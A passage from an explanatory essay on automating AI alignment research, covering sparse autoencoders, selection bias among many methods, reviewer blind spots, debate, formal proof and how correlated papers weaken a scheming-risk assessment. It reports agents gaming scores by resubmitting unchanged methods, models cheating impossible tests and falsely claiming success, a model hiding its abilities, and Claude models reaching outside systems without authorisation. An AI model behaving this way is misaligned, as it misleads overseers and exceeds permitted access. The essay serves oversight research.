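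He groups measures with conceptual research because nothing reliably shows whether a new measure is an improvement. An agent can quickly test a new training method by checking whether the score went down, but it cannot test a new definition of deception this way, because the old score may be what needs replacing. Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research. These could help, but they would depend on their designers' judgement of which conceptual work is good.

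Direct alignment work may eventually raise the same problem. Cotton-Barratt imagines a system that already cares about being aligned and helps decide how its training should change it. The system would apply its own concept of alignment, and he thinks it would be hard to be confident that this concept was good enough to start from.

### When agents write the measures

People wrote the measures that agents have optimised so far, including the performance gap recovered. Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws in measures written by agents to be harder to find than flaws in measures written by people. Besides the errors that reviewers tend to miss, an agent may make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, it might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

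Suppose an agent designs a measure of deception that counts only false statements. Out of 1,000 reports by a model, 60 mislead the reader with a false statement and 40 by leaving something out. Other agents then find a training method that cuts the false statements to 5 but raises the misleading omissions to 70. The score improves by 92 per cent, but the number of misleading reports falls by only 25 per cent, from 100 to 75. Every later project that uses the score will favour methods that teach models to mislead by omission.

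A person could easily write the same bad measure. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect worse from agents, but they report no experiment comparing agents with people. Researchers could run one by asking both groups to write measures for models with known secrets, then counting how many flaws independent reviewers missed in each set.

### Looking for concepts inside a model

Sparse autoencoders extract candidate concepts from a model without anyone naming them first. They are probably the closest thing in alignment research to the data-driven science Pietsch describes.

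As a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers suspect that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible lists and using only a few directions at once. If so, a list x is approximately a sum,

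x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is the direction of a concept, each z is the strength of that concept, and most of the z's are zero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the directions, or "features", from a large number of examples. If x̂ is its reconstruction of x, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) extracted 73,728 features from one layer of a small model, though the layer has only 2,304 numbers. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature. Early studies found features for DNA sequences and legal language.

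The method requires a hypothesis about how models store concepts, but not about which concepts a model has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, expresses fair confidence that the method can recover a model's concepts if that hypothesis is true.

#### Why some researchers turned away

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They had used the autoencoders' features to detect users seeking harmful help, including users who disguised their requests in ways absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, did this almost perfectly. A classifier using about 20 autoencoder features learned the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder on more conversations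 closed only about half the gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also reports no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders over simple methods.

A probe needs labelled examples, however, so somebody must already have the concept of a harmful request. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders may be powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts even if they are weak tools for acting on known ones. For example, Smith's team learned from the features that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar flaws in data with simpler methods.

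It is also hard to tell whether the features are real. Korznikov's team made artificial activations from 3,200 known features and tested four autoencoder designs on them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth found 43 per cent, although all four reconstructed the activations fairly well. They found mostly the common features, so they may miss a rarely used concept, such as a plan to hide something.

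On a real model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose features they kept random or nearly random. On an automated test of interpretability, the best of these versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that even autoencoders trained on untrained networks often score similarly to those trained on real models. The standard scores for sparse autoencoders thus have poor construct validity, since a feature can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

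Sparse autoencoders do better when compared with expert knowledge. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), features from a sparse autoencoder matched 58 clinical concepts experts had marked, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for the model's individual numbers. Training therefore seems to find something that random directions lack, but researchers can make this comparison only for concepts experts already have.

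#### How researchers use them now

Sparse autoencoders are still used as one tool among several. Anthropic tried them in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for studying behaviour that matters for safety. Researchers start from a worrying conversation and look for the features that were active in it. These have included features for distress and for awareness of being tested. But even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of which concern only grammar or particular words.

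Averaging a model's activations over its whole reply may help. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a reply 77 per cent of the time, though they were less useful for distinguishing one reply from another.

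### Which conceptual tasks a machine could take over

AI systems can already do a good deal of conceptual work when people can check the result more easily than produce it. A language model can propose definitions of deception and look for cases, like the disabled test, that fit one definition but not another. Agents can turn a definition into a test, find where two measures disagree, and remove the parts of a theory that add nothing to its predictions. Sparse autoencoders and translations of a model's internal activity can suggest concepts that nobody had considered.

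People still have to choose between definitions and judge whether a measure that worked on one model means the same thing on the next. Africa's view that this kind of work has become the bottleneck fits the evidence here, although few experiments have tested it directly. People also have to notice when a successful description leaves out something important. An astronomer who could predict the planets' motions perfectly, for example, might have failed to notice that the description lacked any concept of force.

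The orbit and Auto-Psych experiments do not show whether an AI system could make these judgements, because their designers rewarded prediction and never asked the systems to choose a concept for a purpose.

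## How a single automated result can be checked

Someone still has to decide whether a particular result is right, no matter who supplies the concepts and measures. AI agents have made this checking a larger share of the work. In the study of ten faults, they produced about 150 scored methods per fault within two days, at roughly $6 per method for the agents alone. Having an experienced researcher spend an hour checking one method would cost more than twenty times as much.

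Reichenbach distinguished discovering an idea from justifying it, and only discovery has become easy. Even if Popper was right that an idea's origin has no bearing on whether it is correct, the number of ideas a team has tried affects how much a good score proves. A high score is better evidence for the only method a team tested than for the best of 150.

### The best of 150 scores

Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each deserves a score of 50. Each measured score also contains a random error, independent of the others and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. About two thirds of the scores will then fall between 48 and 52. The chance that a given method scores above 54 is only 2.3 per cent, but the chance that none of them does is

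0.977¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03.

At least one method will therefore almost certainly look 4 points better than it is. On average, the highest of 150 such errors is about 2.65 standard deviations above zero, so the winner looks better than it is by

2.65 × 2 ≈ 5.3 points.

The exaggeration would be about 3.1 points with ten methods and about 6.5 with a thousand. Large tables produce accidental correlations for the same reason.

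Real methods differ in quality, so luck exaggerates the best score less than it would if they were all equally good. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, random error accounts for only a tenth of the total variance. The winner then leads the average method by about 17 points, of which only about 1.7 are luck. The exaggeration matters most late in a search, when the leading methods are nearly equal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it biases their agents' best scores upwards. Some of their agents exploited the effect by resubmitting an unchanged method, and one described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

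### Fresh tests, frozen write-ups and new models

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new data. The error in the new score is as likely to lower it as to raise it, so on average the exaggeration disappears. This works only if nobody uses the new score to choose among methods. If a team picks whichever of five equally good finalists does best on the new test, the winner's score is again about 2.3 points too high.

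Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from the agents, using the operating system to block access instead of trusting them to obey a rule. They then used that benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to study further, so they treat it as part of the selection for those methods. They rely on the later audits as the real test because they did not use them to select anything.

A held-out test cannot reveal a flaw it shares with earlier tests, such as counting only false statements as deception. The audits were a better check than another benchmark of the same kind would have been, because they tested the model in whole conversations. However, an AI model still judged what counted as misconduct.

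Another remedy is to make agents explain a method before they know whether it works. In Chen and colleagues' study, the system froze each agent's short paper before the agent saw any result and later published it unchanged, so the agent could not invent a better rationale after seeing the result. The monitoring model also rejected papers that left out a detail someone would need to repeat the work.

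Freezing a paper does not reduce the role of luck, because an agent can write 150 honest papers and still get its best score by chance. It also does not show that the agent's explanation is correct. A method might reduce flattery by making the model disagree more often, even though the agent's paper predicted that the model would pay more attention to evidence. A stricter version would require the agent to state in advance which further result would count against its explanation. The monitor was also based on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same things they did.

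The third remedy is to repeat the work on a different model. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected also worked on larger models, so they probably did not just exploit a peculiarity of one small model. The researchers also had 12 agents work for a week on each of two much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten faults together. This shows that the agents can succeed on larger models, but because they searched for new methods, it does not show that a method found on a small model will carry over.

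Replication can miss faults that appear only in more capable models. A method that stops a small model from lying may teach a more capable model to lie only when nobody can check. Repeating an experiment with the same benchmarks also repeats any mistakes in them.

### Why errors may get past reviewers

These remedies work best against luck and careless analysis. Reviewers still have to notice a faulty measure or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more errors in research by AI agents than in research by people.

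Carlsmith is more hopeful, at least about experimental work, because scientists have generally judged such work well. He also argues that companies have a commercial incentive to stop agents from flattering their reviewers or cheating on tests, because this behavior also spoils research on making AI more capable. But he accepts that companies may solve the problem too late, and that mistakes in alignment can do more harm, since a company can try again after a failed training run but may not be able to after releasing a dangerous model.

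#### Selection for approval

If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss, but this alone does not mean that more errors get through. Suppose an agent's papers contain 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 80, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 1. Training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, so 19 errors remain. At the same rates, reviewers catch 9 of these 19, compared with 81 of the original 100, but the number they miss falls from 19 to 10.

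Training may also create subtle errors, because a convincing but wrong argument can earn as much approval as a correct one. If the subtle errors rose to 30 and reviewers still caught a tenth of them, they would miss 28 errors in total, more than before training.

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models oversell their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise every false report. The figures do not show how often a reviewer who lacks the answer would be fooled. The experts who rejected the agents' two conference papers easily found the main faults, which fits Carlsmith's view, but most reviewers will not have spent months on the same questions.

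#### Unfamiliar mistakes

Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Language models can sometimes identify a text's author from very slight clues. A model under test might therefore detect that another AI system wrote the test, even if a human reviewer saw nothing unusual in it.

The evidence on this is mixed. The agents that tackled open questions made familiar mistakes, but those that worked with weak teachers found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. Carlsmith's confidence in science is reasonable for mistakes that eventually show up in some result, since reviewers learn what to look for each time one is discovered, but less so for mistakes that nobody discovers before the company relies on the work.

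#### Volume

Checking the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study for an hour each would take one person 40 working weeks. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under such pressure to read quickly and trust the agents too much, as people often do with automated systems.

For research with a score, reviewers can avoid most of this work. They need to closely examine the winning method for each fault, ten in this case, but can skip most of the failures. They cannot skip experiments when a conclusion depends on hundreds of them together, because an error in any one could matter.

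#### Arguments people cannot follow

An AI system might justify a method with concepts that no person has, or with patterns it has learned from more data than anyone could read, and nobody could say which step was wrong. So far this is mostly a forecast. People can understand the methods in both Anthropic studies, although some are complicated. Carlsmith's argument from the history of science is not very reassuring here, because the work scientists judged was nearly always done by other people, who could explain it to them.

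#### Measuring what reviewers miss

None of this evidence measures how many errors reviewers of alignment research miss. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay on how such automation might fail, describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI output without warning them and count the flaws they find. Researchers who missed simple flaws could not be expected to find harder ones. The proposal's author has not run the experiment and now thinks the design mostly does not work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

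Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, but two reviewers could estimate the number of real errors without them by working separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 60 per cent of the first one's errors. If she has also found 60 per cent of all errors, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 in total. The two lists contain 36 different errors, so about 4 remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of error, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

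All these checks would have to be stricter for an agent that sabotaged its research, because it could put errors where reviewers were least likely to look.

### Claims that are unsafe to verify

Later experiments have corrected many bad judgements in science. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Some claims about AI systems present a further difficulty because the decisive test would itself be dangerous.

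*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Charlie Griffin for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, calls such work "unsafe to verify". The most informative way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but if the drug is poisonous, the test harms them. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but a drug that works there may fail in the body. Researchers often have to accept a less direct test because it is safer.

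Griffin compares this with training an AI system to make money. A company could reward it for the value of an imaginary portfolio, then a real one, and finally a whole business. Each measure is more direct and riskier than the last, but the risks increase gradually, and even a reckless company could survive several failures and learn from them. Griffin means only that the company can get useful feedback without a catastrophe, not that building such a system is safe.

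The equivalent test for a superintelligence would be releasing it, which might end in disaster, and the safer substitutes may be misleading. For example, developers who reward research that looks good to human evaluators may get research that looks good but isn't.

Many alignment claims can be tested directly. A team that says its method reduces flattery can measure flattery, and little harm follows if the team is wrong. It is harder to safely test a claim that a model would not seize power if it had a real chance. Automated research could therefore make rapid progress on the first kind of claim but almost none on the second. Griffin warns that if AI systems get better feedback on capability than on alignment, automated alignment could fail even if the alignment problem is solvable.

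How serious this is depends partly on how much we can learn about superhuman models from experiments on present ones, and on whether abilities grow smoothly. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures may be small enough for us to survive and informative enough to prevent larger ones. One reader replied to Griffin that progress has so far been rapid but continuous. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that waits to misbehave until it can succeed could change its behaviour suddenly even if abilities grow gradually.

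### Training on tasks people can check

If trial and error cannot correct the most important judgements, agents have to make them well the first time. One approach is to train them on a task that people can grade, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, until they do well on new examples. Developers then rely on this skill to generalise to a related task that people cannot grade, such as designing better tests.

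According to Bowkis and colleagues, an agent's skill at the training task must indicate skill at the real task, and that skill must carry over from training to actual use. They worry less about the second requirement because developers can keep training the agent while it works.

The first requirement is harder to confirm. Suppose people have graded an agent's answers to thousands of questions. The agent may have learned to give true answers or to give answers that the graders believe. These are the same answers wherever the graders are right, so nobody can tell from the agent's record which it learned. The imaginary team in Vienna had the same problem when the priest's visits always coincided with autopsies.

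Researchers can create the missing variation in fields where somebody knows the answer. For example, they could train an agent on non-experts' judgements about chemistry, then ask it questions that non-experts usually get wrong. If it gives the answers that expert chemists accept, it has learned more than the non-experts' opinions. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on completed research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ended. More such projects would be available for older models, but those models would be less capable.

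Some people expect agents to acquire good judgement simply from training on more tasks with checkable answers. Models already write well, for example, although no formula defines good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers can reward good writing directly because people can recognise it. Improvement in writing is therefore weak evidence that training on checkable tasks produces good judgement where people cannot recognise it.

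Carlsmith mentions the more direct option of training a system to imitate an excellent researcher so closely that people could trust it as much as they trust the researcher. Experiments could show how closely the system imitates the researcher on familiar problems. But it would be most useful on unfamiliar problems, where there is no record of the researcher's work to compare with its own.

The main difficulty for all these versions is confirming that good judgement has carried over to tasks people cannot grade. This requires either a way to grade those tasks or a theory of generalisation reliable enough to make grading unnecessary, and neither exists yet for the judgements that matter most.

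### Debate and other help with judging

The other approach, scalable oversight, aims to improve the grading itself. Some improvements are ordinary. A company can choose and train its reviewers more carefully, make agents point out the decisions a result depends on, or have experts revise their opinions after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough for the hardest judgements.

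In debate, a more ambitious method, one AI system defends a piece of research and another attacks it. The critic chooses the part of the argument it considers weakest, the defender breaks that part into smaller claims, and the critic chooses again. They continue until they disagree about a single claim, which a human judge can check without reading the rest of the argument. If each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds reduce an argument of a million steps to one step, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

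Having a critic look for errors is efficient when every step of an argument must be correct, because the critic needs to find only one. This works only if the critic can find the error and a judge can recognise it. Developers could use the judge's verdicts to train both the critic and the system making the argument, in the hope that honest arguments win more often than dishonest ones.

The main difficulty is still that experts may disagree about the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about an ordinary one. Small errors also add up. If an assessment depends on 20 such answers and reviewers get each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that all 20 are right is

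0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Somebody has to work out which wrong answers would change the conclusion, since not all of them would. Many of the answers are also probabilities, which a judge cannot simply mark right or wrong. Combining them is even harder if the evidence is correlated.

Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless think the method is useful if the smaller questions are easier than the original one. Carlsmith adds that the method does not have to work for arbitrarily intelligent systems at first. Reviewers only have to judge research as good as that of the best human experts, and could then use the agents that produce it to develop better methods.

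### Formal proof

Formal proof avoids most of these difficulties. A mathematician or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in an exact language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the rules, however the proof was found. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Picking the best of 150 attempts can favor a noisy score that was high by luck, but a valid proof found after 149 failures is as good as one found on the first attempt.

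A checker can also verify arguments too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to write a complete proof of the theorem in the language Lean. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same approach to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers had been testing these libraries by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crashed. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected results of such tests into exact statements about the compiled programs, and Claude proved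 them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs. As with Hempel's sodium salts, the next case may always differ from the ones already tested. A proof is a deduction, so it covers all the cases at once.

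A proof holds only under its assumptions. Claude's proofs concern a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one task at a time. They do not show that the libraries have no other bugs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) objects to calling software "formally verified" without saying which properties were proved. He argues that the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker need outside review, even though the proof does not. Verifying compiled programs removes the need to trust the compiler, but people still have to trust the description of the machine.

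#### Proving the wrong statement

A checker can establish that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement expresses what somebody meant. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. Its author requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

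In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long some problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's machine-checked proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. For Anthropic's result, AI models compared the formal proof with the printed version. The proof checker could confirm each formal proof, but a separate check was needed to establish that the formal theorem matched the announced one.

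AI systems can help with this comparison. In Amster and colleagues' method, one model translates the formal statement into ordinary English without access to the original requirement, so it cannot simply repeat it. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages, some of them deliberately altered. The average of its success rates on faithful and faulty statements was between 88 and 93 per cent, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for a single model given both texts.

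Most of the two-step method's improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. When the single model also had a list of harmless differences and common mistakes, it caught 96 per cent of the faulty statements in Lean, while the two-step method caught 88 per cent. For safety work, a missed fault usually matters more than a false alarm, so the two-step method could be the worse choice despite its better average. Its advantage also almost disappeared with the strongest judge the researchers tried.

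*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of formal statements about programs, warns that human reviewers can also miss subtle faults, even when they check the statements directly. Some faults came to light only when Claude tried to prove something from the statement, after an earlier formal check had missed them. So trying to use a definition can be a good way to test it.

Formal methods could settle some useful questions, though Carlsmith considers them less central to alignment research than experiments. For example, a team might prove that the software confining an agent never lets it open a network connection, because engineers can define a network connection exactly. To prove that the agent never deceives anyone, the team would first need an exact definition of deception, and a proof checker would not detect that the definition was poor.

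## How many results add up to a safety judgement

Before a company releases a new model, somebody has to combine many results into an overall safety assessment. That assessment can be badly wrong even if reviewers have found every result sound, because each result is still uncertain and the uncertainties may have a common source. For example, two papers may use the same method or assume the same theory, or the same AI model may have written both.

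Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, a theory that training leads a language model to play a particular character. If the theory is right, a model that behaves well in tests is probably playing an honest character and will keep doing so. If it is wrong, good behaviour in tests may reveal little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but invented ones show how large the effect of relying on a single theory can be.

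### Ten reassuring papers

Suppose a company puts the chance that its model is scheming at 20 per cent before it reads ten papers. Each paper has an 80 per cent chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe, and a 40 per cent chance if it is scheming. All ten results are reassuring.

The odds of scheming start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. A reassuring result is half as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one, so each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become

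1/4 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096,

and the chance of scheming is about 0.02 per cent.

But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, and that each paper then has an 80 per cent chance of a reassuring result whether or not the model is scheming. For a safe model, the chance of ten reassuring papers is the same as before:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.1074.

A scheming model can get ten reassuring papers in two ways. The theory may be true and all ten papers may have missed the scheming by chance, or the theory may be false:

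0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0107 = 0.0108.

Ten reassuring papers are therefore about a tenth as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one (0.0108 ÷ 0.1074 ≈ 0.101). The odds of scheming fall to 0.25 × 0.101 ≈ 0.025, a probability of about 2.5 per cent. This is a hundred times the first estimate. The ten papers contained no mistakes, but the first estimate wrongly multiplied their results as if they were independent.

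Many tests can rest on one false assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Anyone who treated each of the partner's tests as separate evidence that the testing was contained would have been wrong about all the affected tests at once.

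### Why more papers barely help

The company might respond by ordering more research. This table gives the chance of scheming after different numbers of reassuring papers.

| Reassuring papers | Theory certainly true | 1% chance it is false | 10% chance it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.27% | 2.46% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 0.25% | 2.44% |

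The possibility that the theory is false hardly matters after one reassuring paper, but after ten it accounts for 99 per cent of the remaining risk that the model is scheming. More papers of the same kind cannot bring that risk below 2.4 per cent, because they would be just as reassuring if the theory were false.

Enthusiasts for big data ran into the same limit. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger were willing to accept more errors in exchange for far more data. This is a good bargain when the errors are independent, because they tend to cancel out, but errors with a common cause do not. If a share ρ of the variance in each measurement's error is common to all of them, the average of n measurements is only as precise as the average of

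n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, ten measurements are worth 5.3 independent ones and a thousand are worth 9.9. No number of measurements is worth more than ten.

This would not surprise Pietsch, who values varied cases over numerous ones. None of the ten papers tested the model under conditions where the shared theory would make a difference, so they are like hospital records in which the priest and the autopsies always appear together.

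The example is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the papers provide no information if the theory is false. Suppose instead that, in that case, a scheming model would get a reassuring result 70 per cent of the time rather than 80. The chance of scheming would be about 0.7 per cent after ten papers and 0.003 per cent after fifty. Many papers can therefore make up for a doubtful assumption, but only if the method still provides a little information when the assumption is false.

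### People and agents with the same blind spots

Human researchers have always shared some mistaken assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists designed and interpreted many experiments on the assumption that the aether existed, so the number of experiments was not evidence that it did. Reviewers share biases too, so a second reviewer may approve a paper for the same bad reason as the first.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make the problem worse. Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Different models may have learned from much the same texts. Developers may also have trained several agents with the same reward model, a program that scores their answers, and any bias in its scores will affect them all. Agents also produce more papers than people do, so an assessor has more connections to look for.

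This is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure it. Models from different companies have been found to propose similar hypotheses, but this is only indirect support, because similar ideas need not contain the same errors. Researchers could measure the overlap by giving people and agents questions with known answers. If two agents each get 10 per cent of the questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 per cent. If both are wrong on 6 per cent, the second agent can expose at most four in ten of the first one's errors. Comparing these figures with those for pairs of human researchers would show which group's errors overlap more.

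Agents also have an advantage over human researchers here that Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss. A company can cheaply have a new copy of an agent repeat a study while assuming that the shared theory is false, whereas nobody can rerun thirty years of human physics to see what physicists would have concluded without the aether. The copy would have the same weights as the original agent, but any conclusions that changed would show which results had depended on the theory.

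The connections between results can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model behaves strategically during training to influence how the training changes it. Many papers may reasonably assume that current models cannot do this. If the next model can, the results of all those papers fail together, and an assessor who relied on their past record of agreement would have no warning.

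### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published an assessment of this kind, its *Risk Report* (2026), in August 2026. The part on misalignment consists of eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training processes, details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

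These four supports may not be independent. Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, its alignment tests are weaker evidence, and so is its experience with earlier models, to the extent that it judged those models by similar tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models Anthropic had in July was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

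They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples found only in the private version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument from limited capability is useful because it doesn't depend on the alignment tests. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect even if it is scheming and has fooled every tester. But the argument will stop working as models improve. It also assumes that models aren't hiding their abilities, and GPT-6 Astra did hide its abilities on safety research tasks. A scheming model might both hide its abilities and behave well in alignment tests, so both lines of evidence could be wrong at once.

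Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. It is not a second, independent assessment, because an error in Anthropic's data could have misled both organisations. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the evidence that the model was aligned. METR considered several of the supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

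In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that it had.

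METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in all three reviews, but it repeatedly relied on other evidence to reach them. This is a reason to trust the conclusions more than Anthropic's methods.

Evidence can be hard to combine even with better access to it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot easily check this judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence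 METR found most informative.

### Mapping the dependencies

An assessor could try to write down how the results depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues point to a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020 for safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is safe. The method uses Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams where an arrow from one uncertain claim to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first.

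For the ten papers, the diagram would have one circle for whether the model is scheming, one for whether the shared theory is true, and one for each paper, with arrows from the first two circles to all ten papers. The assessor then fills in the chance of a reassuring paper in each case:

| Model | Theory | Chance of a reassuring paper |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | True | 80% |
| Scheming | True | 40% |
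| Safe | False | 80% |
| Scheming | False | 80% |

A computer can calculate the rest, and the result is 2.5 per cent. If the assessor leaves out the circle for the theory, the result is 0.02 per cent.

The network therefore helps only with dependencies that somebody has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues point out that comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the others. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities for three papers: all three are wrong, only the first is wrong, only the second is wrong, or only the third is wrong. Each paper is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, just as if they were independent. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as independence would predict.

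The probabilities are also hard to estimate. No experiment directly measures the chance that the theory is false, and experts could reasonably disagree about it. Raising it from 1 to 30 per cent raises the chance of scheming after ten papers from about 0.3 to 7 per cent. The tables can also become very large. A paper that depends on ten yes-or-no assumptions needs a table with 1,024 rows, unless the assessor assumes that some of the assumptions do not interact.

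For these reasons, the network's final figure deserves little trust, but drawing the network is still worthwhile. Two assessors who disagree about the risk can use it to find which assumption they disagree about, and a company can see which assumption most needs testing. An assessor can also add a circle for assumptions nobody has identified, and estimate its probability from how often earlier assessments missed something.

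### A few decisive studies

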